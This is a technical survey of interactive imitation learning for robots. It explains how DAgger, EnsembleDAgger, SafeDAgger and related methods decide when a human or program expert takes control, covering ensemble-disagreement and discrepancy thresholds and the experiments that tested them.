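# Ensemble disagreement as the trigger for expert takeover in interactive imitation learning

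## How robots learn from corrections, and who decides when to correct them

Imitation learning teaches a robot by example. An expert performs a task, and an algorithm trains a policy on the recorded demonstrations. The policy is a function, these days a neural network, that turns what the robot observes into an action. The expert is usually a person operating the robot by remote control, though in many simulated experiments it is a program. In *interactive* imitation learning, the expert stays involved after the first demonstrations. The robot practises, the expert takes over when something goes wrong or seems about to, and the algorithm retrains the policy (called the "learner" during training) with the corrections added to the data.

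A person watching the robot can decide when to take over, or the robot can use a rule to decide when to ask for help. Some of these rules use an ensemble, which is a set of networks trained on the same task from different random initial weights or different samples of the data. The robot continues on its own while the networks propose similar actions, and the expert takes over when they disagree.

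### Why copying demonstrations is not enough

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, learns only from the expert's demonstrations. It trains the policy to match the expert's actions as closely as possible, averaged over the states (momentary situations of the robot and its surroundings) that the expert passed through. But once the policy runs by itself, its own actions determine which states come next. If a car steers slightly too far left, the next camera image shows a position in the lane that the expert never occupied. The policy has no example to follow there, so its next error is likely to be larger.

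*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes two video games in which the learner failed in situations that the expert's demonstrations barely covered. In a kart race on a track floating in space, a controller trained on a person's laps kept falling off. Training on more laps did not help, because they were nearly all alike and taught it little about recovering from mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., the learner often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from well back, so it had never shown how to get past an obstacle from right beside it.

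There is a standard bound on the damage. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and ε the probability per step that the learner departs from the expert's action, measured on the expert's own states. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the expected total cost J satisfies

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

T is squared because the robot can make a mistake at any step, and a single mistake may spoil all the steps that follow. With ε = 0.001, the robot's total cost could exceed the expert's by up to 10 on a 100-step task and by up to 40 on a 200-step task. Some tasks reach this worst case.

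Later work has revised the quadratic bound in both directions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning's error can grow only linearly with T when the expert is deterministic, one policy serves for all time steps, the class of candidate policies contains the expert's, and training uses the logarithmic loss (which penalises the learner for giving the expert's action a low probability). Under those conditions, interaction with the expert brings no general advantage. But the result requires the learner to match the expert's action exactly most of the time, which is reasonable when choosing among a few buttons but not achievable when setting a joint angle. For continuous actions, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a smooth, deterministic policy that learns only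 from demonstrations can make errors that grow exponentially with T, even in systems where disturbances die away by themselves. Policies that output several actions at a time, or sample them from a diffusion model, did better in their simulations. These newer designs reduce the problem, but there is still a case for correcting robots.

### The DAgger loop and its guarantee

Ross and colleagues' remedy was to collect the expert's answers in the states that the learner itself gets into. They named the method DAgger, for Dataset Aggregation, and most of the methods that follow are variations on its loop:

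1. The robot runs the task under a mixture of expert and learner. At each step the expert's action goes to the motors with probability β, and the learner's with probability 1 − β. In the first round β is usually 1, which makes it an ordinary demonstration.
2. The expert supplies the correct action for every state the robot visited, no matter who was acting at the time. These answers are the labels.
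3. The algorithm merges the new pairs of state and action with all the pairs from earlier rounds.
4. It retrains the learner on the whole collection, lowers β, and starts again. After the last round it keeps whichever policy does best on a validation test.

In the kart game, 15 rounds of about one lap each produced a policy that never fell off the track. The mixing in step 1 is optional, and Ross and colleagues often got the best results by dropping the expert's share to zero after the first round. In Mario, halving the share each round worked slightly better, possibly because the expert occasionally got Mario unstuck, which allowed more varied data to be collected from later in the level.

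The guarantee is J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. Here ε is the error of the best single policy in hindsight, averaged over the states visited in all the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to J if the expert acts from then on. The bound grows linearly in T only if u stays small, which means the expert can get back on course within a few steps. If one wrong action drops the robot off a cliff, u can grow with T and the bound is quadratic again.

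Other conditions matter just as much. Some policy in the class has to do well on all the collected states, or ε is large and the bound is useless. The expert's share of control has to average out to zero over the rounds. The loss has to be bounded, at least as large as the chance of departing from the expert's action, and strongly convex (roughly bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). The kart's regularised linear controller has a strongly convex loss, but a neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its weights, so for nearly every system discussed below the theorem is more a motivation than a guarantee. The theorem also assumes unlimited practice runs per round. With only a few, the number of rounds in the proof rises to the order of u²T².

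The bound also compares the learner only with the expert, however good or bad the expert is. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks and stepped in when they judged that it was failing or making too little progress. The person's action scored higher than the robot's on a reference value function in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections.

### From a coin toss to a gate

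The rule that determines at each moment whether learner or expert controls the robot is the gate. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, in *HG-DAgger*, write it as a function g that equals 1 when the expert is in control and 0 otherwise, so that

executed action = g × expert's action + (1 − g) × learner's action.

In DAgger, g is a weighted coin toss. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) point out in *EnsembleDAgger* that the learner acts with probability 1 − β however dangerous its proposed action is. In a driving test of DAgger, Kelly and colleagues started β at 0.85 and multiplied it by 0.85 after each round. With those settings, β is about 0.44 by the fifth round, so the learner steers on about 56% of steps and is as likely to steer just short of a parked car as on a clear road. A higher β would make training safer, but it would also push the data back towards plain demonstrations,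 which was the original problem.

The coin flip also causes problems for human experts. At β = 0.5, control switches between the expert and the learner on half of all steps on average. Kelly and colleagues argue that a person feels this as lag in the controls and tends to over-correct. At β = 0, the person's actions never reach the car, and Zhang and Cho (2016) note in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that people drive badly without feedback from the vehicle. They also object that DAgger needs the expert to label every state it collects.

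A judgement about the current state can replace the coin. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) calls this human-gated when a person makes the judgement and robot-gated when the robot does. Under human gating, as in HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over at will. That person must stay alert throughout and react in time, and *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (2020) calls the process potentially exhausting. Under robot gating, the robot's own rule triggers the takeover, so the person can do other work or look after several robots in the meantime, as long as the rule detects trouble.

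Robot-gated methods differ in what they measure. EnsembleDAgger uses doubt, the variance of the actions its ensemble members propose in one state. SafeDAgger (Zhang and Cho) and its successor LazyDAgger have no ensemble and instead train a single classifier to predict whether the discrepancy, the distance between the learner's action and the expert's in the same state, is too large. ThriftyDAgger uses an ensemble and also estimates the risk of failing the task.

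Researchers now use both kinds of gate with vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes human-gated corrections for a robot hand, in which control blends from the robot's last command to the operator's over two seconds so that the fingers do not jump at the handover. In *TimelyDAgger* (2026), the robot monitors features of its policy and requests the takeover itself.

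### An early learner that asked for help

Robots that ask for help are older than DAgger. Chernova and Veloso, in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (2009, posted online 2014), built one that used no ensemble and chose from a short list of actions. Before each action, the learner ran two checks. The first treated the current state as unfamiliar if its distance to the nearest demonstrated state was more than three times the average spacing of the data. The second measured the policy's confidence in its chosen action, which could be low even in a familiar state if the teacher had acted differently in similar ones. If either check failed, the learner paused and requested a demonstration. The teacher could also correct an action the learner had just taken, without being asked.

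The experiment used a highway simulator in which a car moving at a fixed speed has to weave through slower traffic. Each demonstration was a single state with the right action. When the teacher chose what to demonstrate, training took 1,300 demonstrations, and the finished policy still spent 2.7% of its time in contact with other cars. When the learner chose, training took 504 demonstrations and the figure fell to 1.9%. The finished policy avoided collisions entirely only when the teacher could correct mistakes. Training with corrections alone took 547 demonstrations, and the car had 278 collisions along the way. Letting the learner request demonstrations as well raised the total to 703 but reduced collisions during training to 188. However, one of the two authors did all the teaching, and because the simulator froze during each request, the experiment did not test the difficulty of a sudden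 handover.

### Which states receive expert labels

A gate determines whether the robot or the expert acts. The methods also make a separate design choice, on which they differ, about which states to add to the training data with expert labels.

| Method | What triggers a takeover | Ensemble? | States with expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Weighted coin toss | No | Every visited state |
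| Confidence-Based Autonomy | Unfamiliar state or low confidence; the teacher may also correct | No | States where the robot asked or the teacher corrected |
| SafeDAgger | One classifier predicts a large discrepancy | No | States the classifier flags |
| LazyDAgger | One classifier predicts a large discrepancy | No | States under expert control |
| EnsembleDAgger | High doubt, or a large discrepancy from the expert's actual action | Yes | Every visited state, as tested |
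| HG-DAgger | A watching human's judgement | Yes, to measure doubt, not to trigger takeover | States under expert control |
| ThriftyDAgger | High doubt (under the name "novelty"), or high estimated risk of failure | Yes | States under expert control |

Menda and colleagues tested EnsembleDAgger with computer programs as experts, which can answer at every step without effort, and they state that they were not trying to reduce queries within an episode. With a human expert, the same procedure would require as much labelling as DAgger.

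Labelling only some states saves a lot of effort, but DAgger's proof then no longer applies, because the ε in its guarantee is the learner's average error over *all* the states visited in the practice runs. If labels exist only where the expert had control, training reduces the error in those states, and the error elsewhere is not measured. A learner that is wrong in a state where the gate doesn't call the expert gets no correction, and the next version will probably be wrong there too. The guarantee also weakens when the gate calls the expert often, because the states visited in practice then differ from those the learner would reach alone. For DAgger's random mixture, the bound on this difference is informative only while β is below 1/T, or one step in a hundred for a task of 100 steps.

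Zhang and Cho maintain that SafeDAgger inherits much of the guarantee if the designer gradually raises the discrepancy threshold, since with a high enough threshold the learner always acts, as in DAgger with β = 0. The learner would indeed always act, but SafeDAgger labels only the states its classifier flags. With such a threshold a correct classifier flags none, so the labels that DAgger's proof relies on would be missing. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) gives a more modest result, an error bound for learning from interventions that still contains the quadratic term, multiplied by a factor that can be small if the designer sets the method's parameter well. At worst the bound is the same as for behaviour cloning. A gated method can therefore do much better than behaviour cloning, but how much better depends on the gate and mostly has to be measured by experiment.

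### Three yardsticks

Data efficiency, one of roughly three things those experiments measure, is how good a policy a given amount of expert data produces. For example, Kelly and colleagues plot driving performance against the number of expert labels, while Zhang and Cho count queries to the expert. Some comparisons instead fix the number of robot steps, so each method ends up with a different number of labels, and a better final policy need not mean a more efficient method.

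Supervisor burden is the human time that the method uses up. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, define it as

B = L × C + D,

where C is the expected number of context switches per episode (changes of control, both directions counted), L is the latency, or the time a person loses to each switch, and D is the expected number of actions the person performs. Time is in units of one action. Ten takeovers of two actions each cost 20L + 20, whereas two takeovers of ten actions each cost 4L + 20. If L is 10, because the person has to put down other work and walk over, that is 220 against 60 for the same amount of demonstration. The ThriftyDAgger paper counts only switches from robot to human and puts the delay in both directions into L, so a raw switch count from one paper is not comparable with one from the other. Neither formula charges for watching. Someone who stares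 at a robot for an hour and steers it for one minute has, on paper, a burden of one minute plus the switching time, which flatters human-gated methods considerably.

Safety needs to be measured separately during and after training. During training, an unfinished policy has partial control, so researchers count collisions or report the training success rate, the share of practice runs that the learner and expert complete together. This rate measures safety only roughly, since a run can include a near miss and still succeed. Raising it also conflicts with reducing the burden on the expert. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) warn in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that fewer interventions may save money but withhold help the robot needed.

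A trained policy has two separate success rates. The autonomous success rate is how often it finishes the task with no help available, and the intervention-aided success rate is how often it finishes when it can still call the expert. A mediocre policy with a gate that calls the expert at the right times can have a low autonomous rate and a high intervention-aided rate. Such a policy may be good enough where staff are on hand, but it is no use where the robot works alone.

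## Disagreement within an ensemble as the takeover signal

To call the expert before anything goes wrong, a robot needs a warning signal that it can compute as it runs. EnsembleDAgger uses the variance of the ensemble's proposed actions as this signal, treating it as a measure of uncertainty. The method assumes that the networks disagree mainly in unfamiliar states and that unfamiliar states are the dangerous ones. Both assumptions are often true but have known exceptions.

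### Why networks agree near their data

When five networks learn from the same demonstrations but start from different random weights, training pulls them all towards the expert's action in the demonstrated states, so their outputs end up close together. In a state unlike any demonstration, the training loss does not directly constrain the outputs, so they still depend on the starting weights and can differ. The same reasoning appears in *Uncertainty Quantification Using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (2020), where high variance marks predictions about molecules that the training data cover poorly.

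For a linear model there is an exact formula. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, considers models that multiply an input x by a list of weights, with more weights than training examples. Each member starts from random weights with variance α², and gradient descent adjusts them until the model fits the data perfectly. The variance of the members' predictions at a new input x is then

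α² × ‖Px‖²,

where Px is the part of x that no combination of the training inputs can reproduce. Training changes the weights only along directions that occur in the data. Along all other directions they keep their random starting values, and these leftovers are the only source of disagreement.

If a linear model has two weights and every training input is (1, 0), training determines the first weight and leaves the second at its initial value. When the initial weights have standard deviation α, the ensemble's predictions at the new input (1, 0.5) have variance 0.25α². That is 0.25 if α is 1 but only 0.0025 if α is 0.1. A threshold on this variance therefore has no absolute meaning, because changing α changes which inputs exceed it.

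Neural networks are not linear, so their ensembles can disagree more or less than the simple linear picture implies. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, point out that random starts produce no disagreement in linear regression if the loss has a single lowest point, since every member ends up there, however little data there is. The loss of a neural network usually has many low points, so random starts do produce some disagreement. But that disagreement need not keep growing with distance from the data. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, trained ensembles of 100 networks on the energies and forces in carbon structures and then applied them well outside the training data. The spread of the predictions often levelled off or shrank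 as the errors grew. If a robot's networks behaved like this, a gate based on doubt would leave the learner in control just as its actions were getting worse.

### Resampling, Gaussian processes and dropout

Ensemble members can be made to differ through random starting weights or through bootstrapping, which trains each network on its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement. Each sample contains about 63% of the distinct examples, so it lacks some states that appear in others, and rare states are missing from several samples. According to *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026), varying only the starting weights captures only the uncertainty they introduce, and bootstrapping adds the uncertainty due to limited data. Neither method reliably reveals errors that come from the networks' shared architecture.

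Bootstrapping gives each network less data to learn from. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), which popularised deep ensembles, got good results with just random starting weights and shuffled data. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that bootstrapping helps when the data are much noisier for some inputs than for others, and otherwise adds little to a well-tuned ensemble. A human operator who is steady in open space and shaky near contact would produce such unevenly noisy data. Menda and colleagues describe no resampling in EnsembleDAgger, which leaves only the random starting weights and the order of the training batches to make their networks differ.

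Menda and colleagues present the ensemble as an approximation to a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance along with each prediction. A Gaussian process computes this variance from the similarity between the new input and the training inputs, so its uncertainty grows away from the data. They use an approximation because Gaussian processes require too much computation with large datasets and many input dimensions. To choose one, they fitted a wavy one-dimensional curve from eight points with a Gaussian process and three kinds of neural model. Two were ensembles, one of plain networks and one of networks that also predicted their own variance. The third was a single network with dropout, which randomly switches off units so that repeated queries give different outputs. The two ensembles looked most like the Gaussian process, and the plain one needed only 300 passes through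 the data, against 2,400 for the other two neural models. They compared the models by eye, after rescaling each model's standard deviations to the same total. The comparison therefore tested whether uncertainty rises in the right places but not whether its size is right, and a fixed threshold depends on that size.

Theory supports the analogy only under special conditions. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) explains that a standard ensemble trained with squared error does not reproduce a Gaussian process's uncertainty, even if its networks are infinitely wide. Adding a fixed random function to each member fixes this. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) proves that, for simplified networks that train only their last layer, the variance across members measures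 how far a prediction would move if the network were much larger. This variance matches the Gaussian process's variance, up to a constant factor, if the network's internal features follow a Gaussian distribution, but not in general. High doubt in a state may therefore mean that the networks are too small for the task, in which case more demonstrations of that state might not be the best remedy. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) is more favourable. Its experiments suggest that ensembles capture the uncertainty due to randomness in training, and that this is the larger part of the uncertainty due to limited data.

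Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) compared the three approaches outside robotics in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*. They trained models to predict the airflow over fastback cars and tested them on two other body shapes. They measured how often a car of the new shape received a higher uncertainty than a fastback, where guessing would score 50%. On estate cars, which differ a lot from fastbacks, an ensemble of five scored 88%, the model uncertainty of a Gaussian process 68% and dropout 65%. On notchbacks, which differ less, all three were close to guessing. The ensemble's spread also grew too slowly, rising only 11% from fastbacks to estates while its pressure error rose 35%. An ensemble therefore seems a reasonable choice for detecting large changes, but it may miss small ones, which a robot drifting off course encounters first.

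### The two conditions for letting the learner act

Let ā be the mean of the networks' proposed actions and σ² their variance. In EnsembleDAgger the learner acts only if

‖ā − expert's action‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ.

If both conditions hold, the robot executes ā. Otherwise it executes the expert's action. Menda and colleagues call the condition on τ the discrepancy rule and the condition on χ the doubt rule. Both thresholds are in squared units, so τ = 0.2 allows a distance of up to about 0.45, and χ = 0.02 allows a standard deviation of up to about 0.14.

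Setting χ to infinity leaves only the discrepancy rule. SafeDAgger trains a single classifier to predict the result of this same comparison, without an ensemble. If τ is set to infinity instead, only the doubt rule remains, and the robot can check it without knowing what the expert would do.

Menda and colleagues' case for using doubt is a chain of assumptions about safety:

1. Experts keep their distance from failure, so demonstrations contain few states close to it.
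2. A state unlike the demonstrations is therefore more likely to be close to failure.
3. Doubt shows how unfamiliar a state is, so it can stand in for closeness to failure, which the robot cannot measure directly.
4. Close to failure, even a small departure from the expert's action may be too much. A robot in the middle of a room can steer somewhat wrongly without harm, but one beside a wall cannot.
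5. The tolerated discrepancy should therefore shrink as doubt grows.

One sentence in the paper describes the ideal bound on discrepancy as an *increasing* function of doubt, when it should be decreasing. This must be a slip, since the next sentence describes trying a bound proportional to the inverse of doubt. A smooth bound like that would have to be tuned for each task, so Menda and colleagues settled for a single step. The tolerated discrepancy is τ when doubt is at most χ and zero above that, because the expert then acts whatever the learner proposes.

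### A worked example

Suppose the action is a single steering command and the ensemble has five networks, with τ = 0.2 and χ = 0.02.

| Situation | Proposed actions | Expert's action | Squared discrepancy | Variance | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar state | 0.10, 0.12, 0.11, 0.09, 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | Learner |
| Agreement by chance | −0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0.0, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.068 | Expert |
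| Shared error | 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.49 | 0.00004 | Expert |

In the familiar state the networks agree with one another and with the expert, so both conditions hold.

Where the agreement is by chance, the mean of the five proposals equals the expert's 0.10, so the discrepancy rule alone would let the learner drive. But the proposals differ from that mean by 0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0. The squares of these differences add up to 0.34, and dividing by five gives a variance of 0.068, more than three times the limit. The networks have not learned what to do in this state, and their errors, which happen to cancel here, probably won't cancel in the next one.

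In the shared-error case, all five networks propose a turn to one side while the expert turns to the other. The variance among their proposals is tiny, so the doubt rule would leave the learner in control. Only the discrepancy rule catches the mistake, and applying it requires the expert's action for comparison.

Shared errors occur in practice. Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash (2023) used disagreement in *DADAgger* to decide which states an expert should label, and they occasionally saw confident predictions of the wrong action. They warn that this can become a cycle in which the learner fails in some state, low disagreement keeps that state out of the training data, and the learner fails there again. When they built a dataset from scratch over 50 rounds, 30 rounds ended in fairly similar failures, which they think may have had this cause.

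A variance computed from five numbers is also rough. Tangsali and colleagues put the typical sampling error of a standard deviation at about 35% for five members, if the members behave like independent draws from a bell curve. EnsembleDAgger compares the variance with χ, and under the same assumption the typical error of a variance is about 71% with five networks and 47% with ten. With five networks, a state whose true variance is at the limit of 0.02 could easily be measured at 0.01 or 0.03. Near the threshold, whether the expert or the novice has control can therefore depend on which networks happen to be in the ensemble.

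### The pendulum experiment

Menda and colleagues first tested the two rules on a simulated pendulum that a motor has to bring to rest at a target position. The pendulum's angle and speed of rotation describe its state completely, so one can map all the states in which a rule would let the learner act. The expert was a control formula. Because the motor's strength is limited, even the expert can recover only from some starting states. The learner was an ensemble of ten networks, and each round of training added one run of at most 100 steps.

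For the maps, they adjusted χ and τ before every round so that both rules gave the learner control over the same share of the states. Under the doubt rule, the permitted states clustered around those the expert had already labelled. The learner could move the pendulum to the edge of this familiar region, where the expert took over and showed what to do next. Under the discrepancy rule, the permitted states were scattered over the map, some of them in dangerous regions, because the learner's output happened to match the expert's in places where it had learned nothing. Near the labelled states, this rule often denied the learner control that would have been harmless. Its runs stayed close to the expert's own path and taught the learner little more than plain demonstrations would have. After the same number of rounds, the learner trained under the doubt rule could bring the pendulum to rest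 from a much larger set of starting states.

Nobody can readjust thresholds like that on a real robot, because it requires knowing the expert's action in every possible state. A further test therefore kept the thresholds fixed for six rounds, with 30 repetitions. A run counted as a failure if it left the region from which the expert could recover. With χ = 0.001, the doubt rule had no failures. The discrepancy rule had failures at both τ = 0.1 and the stricter τ = 0.05. The stricter setting led to fewer failures but slower learning.

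However, the discrepancy rule's setting let the learner act in a region many times larger, so more failures were to be expected. It is more telling that the learner improved faster under the doubt rule, even though it had less freedom. Even with no failures in 30 repetitions, the chance that a training session includes one could still be nearly one in ten.

### The running robot

The second test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six motors, scored on the distance it covers. The expert was a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error to maximise a score), and the learner was an ensemble of five small networks. Training lasted seven rounds of at most 100 steps each. Menda and colleagues tried five values of χ between 0.02 and 0.5, five values of τ between 0.2 and 5, and five pairs of χ and τ, and repeated the training 100 times for every setting.

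The evaluation used two scores, each summed over the seven rounds. The learner's score when running alone measured how quickly it learned. The joint score of learner and expert during data collection stood in for safety, because the task has no defined failure. A permissive gate usually raises the learner's score and lowers the joint one. For the same loss in the joint score, the learner did better under the doubt rule than under the discrepancy rule.

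Using both rules together was the most cautious option because the learner must pass both tests. It always raised the joint score compared with either rule alone. The learner itself did better than under the doubt rule alone for only one pair of thresholds, τ = 0.5 and χ = 0.05, and the improvement was slight. On this evidence, most of EnsembleDAgger's advantage comes from the doubt rule, and the discrepancy rule guards against large errors in familiar states. Menda and colleagues tested only pairs in which τ was ten times χ, so a better combination may exist.

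The same group had already obtained similar results on this task without an ensemble. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017), in *DropoutDAgger*, sampled actions from a single network with dropout and let the learner act if enough of them, 60% in the HalfCheetah test, fell within a set distance of the expert's. This test covers both doubt and discrepancy, because it fails when the actions are widely scattered and when they cluster far from the expert's. In HalfCheetah, DropoutDAgger was the only method that let the learner act without lowering the joint score.

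### How much work the expert does

The program experts labelled every state, so seven rounds of HalfCheetah produced up to 700 labels under any of the rules. The gate changes which states those labels cover, and the results show that it can make them more useful for training while keeping the robot safe. A learner that improves faster might need fewer rounds, but the gate does not reduce the number of labels within a round.

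Menda and colleagues remark in passing that the expert has to be consulted only if the learner passes the doubt rule, which would save queries. It is hard to see how, because the robot needs the expert's action either way, to check the discrepancy when doubt is low and to execute when doubt is high.

Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, call this approach unrealistic for human experts. In a racing game, the player would have to steer the whole time, even on stretches that the learner already drives well. They also describe EnsembleDAgger as adding only the steps under expert control to the training data, whereas the original keeps a label for every step. Results for "EnsembleDAgger" in later papers may therefore refer to a somewhat different method.

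In a later test, reported in *CubeDAgger* (Kobayashi, 2026), a human expert used EnsembleDAgger to teach a four-legged robot to scoop up three balls with a net. The limits were 1 for the distance between the expert's and learner's actions and 0.1 for the standard deviation. Early in the episodes, the learner kept control while making wrong movements. To regain control, the expert had to exaggerate commands until they differed enough from the learner's. When control switched, the exaggerated command went straight to the robot, which in some cases hit a wall. Kobayashi stopped after one trial because the burden on the expert was too heavy.

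The trial was a baseline for Kobayashi's competing method, and it used a light ensemble in which ten output layers shared all their hidden layers. Such members probably disagree less than separate networks would, which may be why doubt stayed low while the learner was still making mistakes. But the problem with the discrepancy rule is more general, because a rule that compares actions gives an expert an incentive to exaggerate their actions.

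Disagreement can reduce the number of labels needed when the expert provides them after the learner's run. In DADAgger, the learner drives throughout, and the expert then labels only the visited states where the learner's predictions disagreed most across repeated queries with dropout. Haridas and colleagues matched DAgger's performance on HalfCheetah with labels for as little as 10% of the states. In a car-racing game with 20% of states labelled, every run produced a successful lap, compared with 40% of runs when the labelled states were chosen at random. This is good evidence that disagreement picks out useful states. But the expert never takes over, so the method doesn't protect the robot during practice or reduce the amount of practice it needs.

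### Where unfamiliar and dangerous come apart

Menda and colleagues concede that their method treats familiar states as safe, and that this assumption fails in some tasks. Their example is a bottleneck, where the expert often has to pass close to failure to reach the goal. Suppose a robot has seen hundreds of demonstrations of a peg going into a hole, and its networks propose positions that differ by about half a millimetre. Disagreement is low, so the learner keeps control, but if the hole leaves only a fifth of a millimetre of room, the learner may well jam the peg. More demonstrations of the same kind lower the disagreement further, whether or not the remaining error is small enough. ThriftyDAgger therefore also estimates the risk of failure.

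The opposite mismatch wastes time rather than damaging equipment. A robot arm may move into an empty part of its workspace that no demonstration covers, where almost any movement would be harmless. Ensemble disagreement is high there, so the gate calls the expert unnecessarily.

Neither problem arises much in the pendulum and running-robot tasks. Menda and colleagues expect their assumption to hold where the expert is designed to keep a margin of safety, and they say the pendulum task satisfies it. So the experiments show that the doubt rule works well when unfamiliar states are the risky ones, but they don't show how often that is true in practice.

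They also concede that they have no method for choosing χ and τ. On HalfCheetah they could try 15 settings 100 times each, but on a physical robot every bad setting either causes crashes or takes up the expert's time. A designer can't copy the values from an earlier project either, because the size of the variance depends on the networks, their starting weights and the units of the action. HG-DAgger offers one alternative, which is to compute a threshold on doubt from the moments when a human chose to take over.

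Kobayashi's simulations with program experts show that results depend heavily on the discrepancy threshold. In three tasks that require continuous balance or careful pushing, a threshold of 1 led the learner to act very differently from the expert, and scores during training dropped sharply. A threshold of 0.1 kept the scores high, but the expert was in control most of the time, and the trained policies handled disturbances less well. Both settings used the same limit on doubt, so that limit did not make up for a loose discrepancy threshold. This fits poorly with Menda and colleagues' HalfCheetah results, where the doubt rule did well without any discrepancy threshold. The shared layers may again partly explain the difference.

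### Experts with more than one way of acting

The method also assumes that the expert acts in essentially one way in any given state, but people often don't. Suppose a driver passes an obstacle straight ahead on the left half the time, with a steering command of −0.5, and on the right the other half, with +0.5. Networks trained to minimise squared error learn the average, 0, which leads into the obstacle. With enough data they all learn this average, so doubt is low even though no expert ever gave that command.

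The discrepancy rule helps only partly. Whichever side the expert chooses, the squared distance from 0 is 0.25, which is above τ = 0.2 but below most of the other values that Menda and colleagues tried on HalfCheetah. The rule can also make the expert take over when the learner is driving well. If the learner has settled on passing to the left and the expert happens to choose the right, the squared distance is 1, which triggers a takeover. Biré and colleagues make this objection to every gate that compares the learner's action with the expert's, including those that only predict the comparison, because when people's actions vary, discrepancy becomes a noisy measure of whether the learner needs help.

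Policies that can represent several choices do not necessarily solve the problem. If three networks steer left and two steer right, each proposal is safe, but the variance is 0.24, twelve times the limit in the worked example. High doubt would then trigger a takeover because there are two good actions, and the average of the five proposals would still be a poor command.

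## Predicting disagreement with the expert, and deciding when to hand control back

The discrepancy rule catches errors that every network in an ensemble shares, but a robot can apply it only if the expert supplies an action at every step. SafeDAgger instead trains a classifier to predict from the current camera image whether the policy's action would be too far from the expert's. It uses a single policy instead of an ensemble, and the expert doesn't have to act until the classifier flags a state. LazyDAgger calls the expert in the same way but changes the rule for returning control to the robot.

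### How SafeDAgger trains its classifier

Zhang and Cho call a state unsafe if

‖learner's action − expert's action‖² > τ,

and safe otherwise. The label depends on the policy as well as the state, so a bend that is unsafe for an early policy can become safe after more training. The procedure has four steps:

1. The expert drives and produces two datasets. The policy learns from one of them by behaviour cloning and never trains on the other.
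2. A program compares the policy's actions with the expert's in both datasets and labels each state safe or unsafe. The classifier learns to predict these labels.
3. The robot drives. At every step the classifier judges the current image, and the expert acts if the verdict is "unsafe".
4. The flagged states join the training data, together with the expert's actions. The policy trains again, and then the classifier does too, with new labels that reflect the new policy. The robot then goes back to step 3.

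In Zhang and Cho's driving experiments, the classifier was a small network that took the visual features from the policy's last convolutional layer and passed them through two more layers. The comparison between the policy and the expert covered only steering, on a scale from −1 to 1, and ignored the brake. With τ = 0.0025, the two steering commands could differ by up to 0.05 for the policy to count as safe. If the expert steers at 0.10, a policy that proposes 0.14 is safe and one that proposes 0.16 is not.

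Zhang and Cho chose this τ from a histogram of the cloned policy's errors so that about 20% of the initial examples would count as unsafe (the exact share was 22.3%). Later users copied the percentage rather than the value of τ. In the ThriftyDAgger paper, Hoque and colleagues ran SafeDAgger as a baseline with a threshold of 0.008, which again marked about 20% of states as unsafe.

The convention gives the classifier plenty of safe and unsafe examples, but the labels have little to do with danger. The worst fifth of the policy's errors may all be harmless on an easy road, and some of the smaller errors may be dangerous on a difficult one. The convention also makes overall accuracy a poor measure of the classifier. A classifier that always predicted "safe" would have been right on 78% of those first examples without ever calling the expert.

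### The driving experiment

Zhang and Cho ran the test in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, after repainting its tracks with lanes to resemble highways. The car ran at 30 control steps per second. The policy's only input was a small image from a front-facing camera, whereas the expert was a program that read the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars directly from the simulator. The expert followed its lane, changed lanes to pass slower cars, and braked when it could do neither. The same program drove forty other cars as traffic. They trained the policy on seven tracks and tested it on three others.

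Each test consisted of up to three laps per track, with and without traffic, and ended early if the car left the road. The cloned policy could not reliably stay on the road alone. When the classifier could hand control to the expert program, the same policy completed every test, and the expert drove only 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy completed every test without the expert. DAgger's policy improved more slowly. The expert's share of the driving also shrank from round to round, although τ stayed fixed.

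The perfect record covers at most nine laps in each condition. The expert was also a rule-based program, whose actions should be easier to predict than a person's.

In the 2017 published version of *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Simulated Driving*, Zhang and Cho report that DAgger made up to 39 times as many expert queries as SafeDAgger. SafeDAgger collected 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 labelled images in its three rounds. DAgger labelled up to 390,000 images per round, from which Zhang and Cho randomly sampled as many as SafeDAgger had collected in that round for training. The ratio is therefore 39 only in the smaller final round, 13 in each of the earlier rounds, and about 17 overall.

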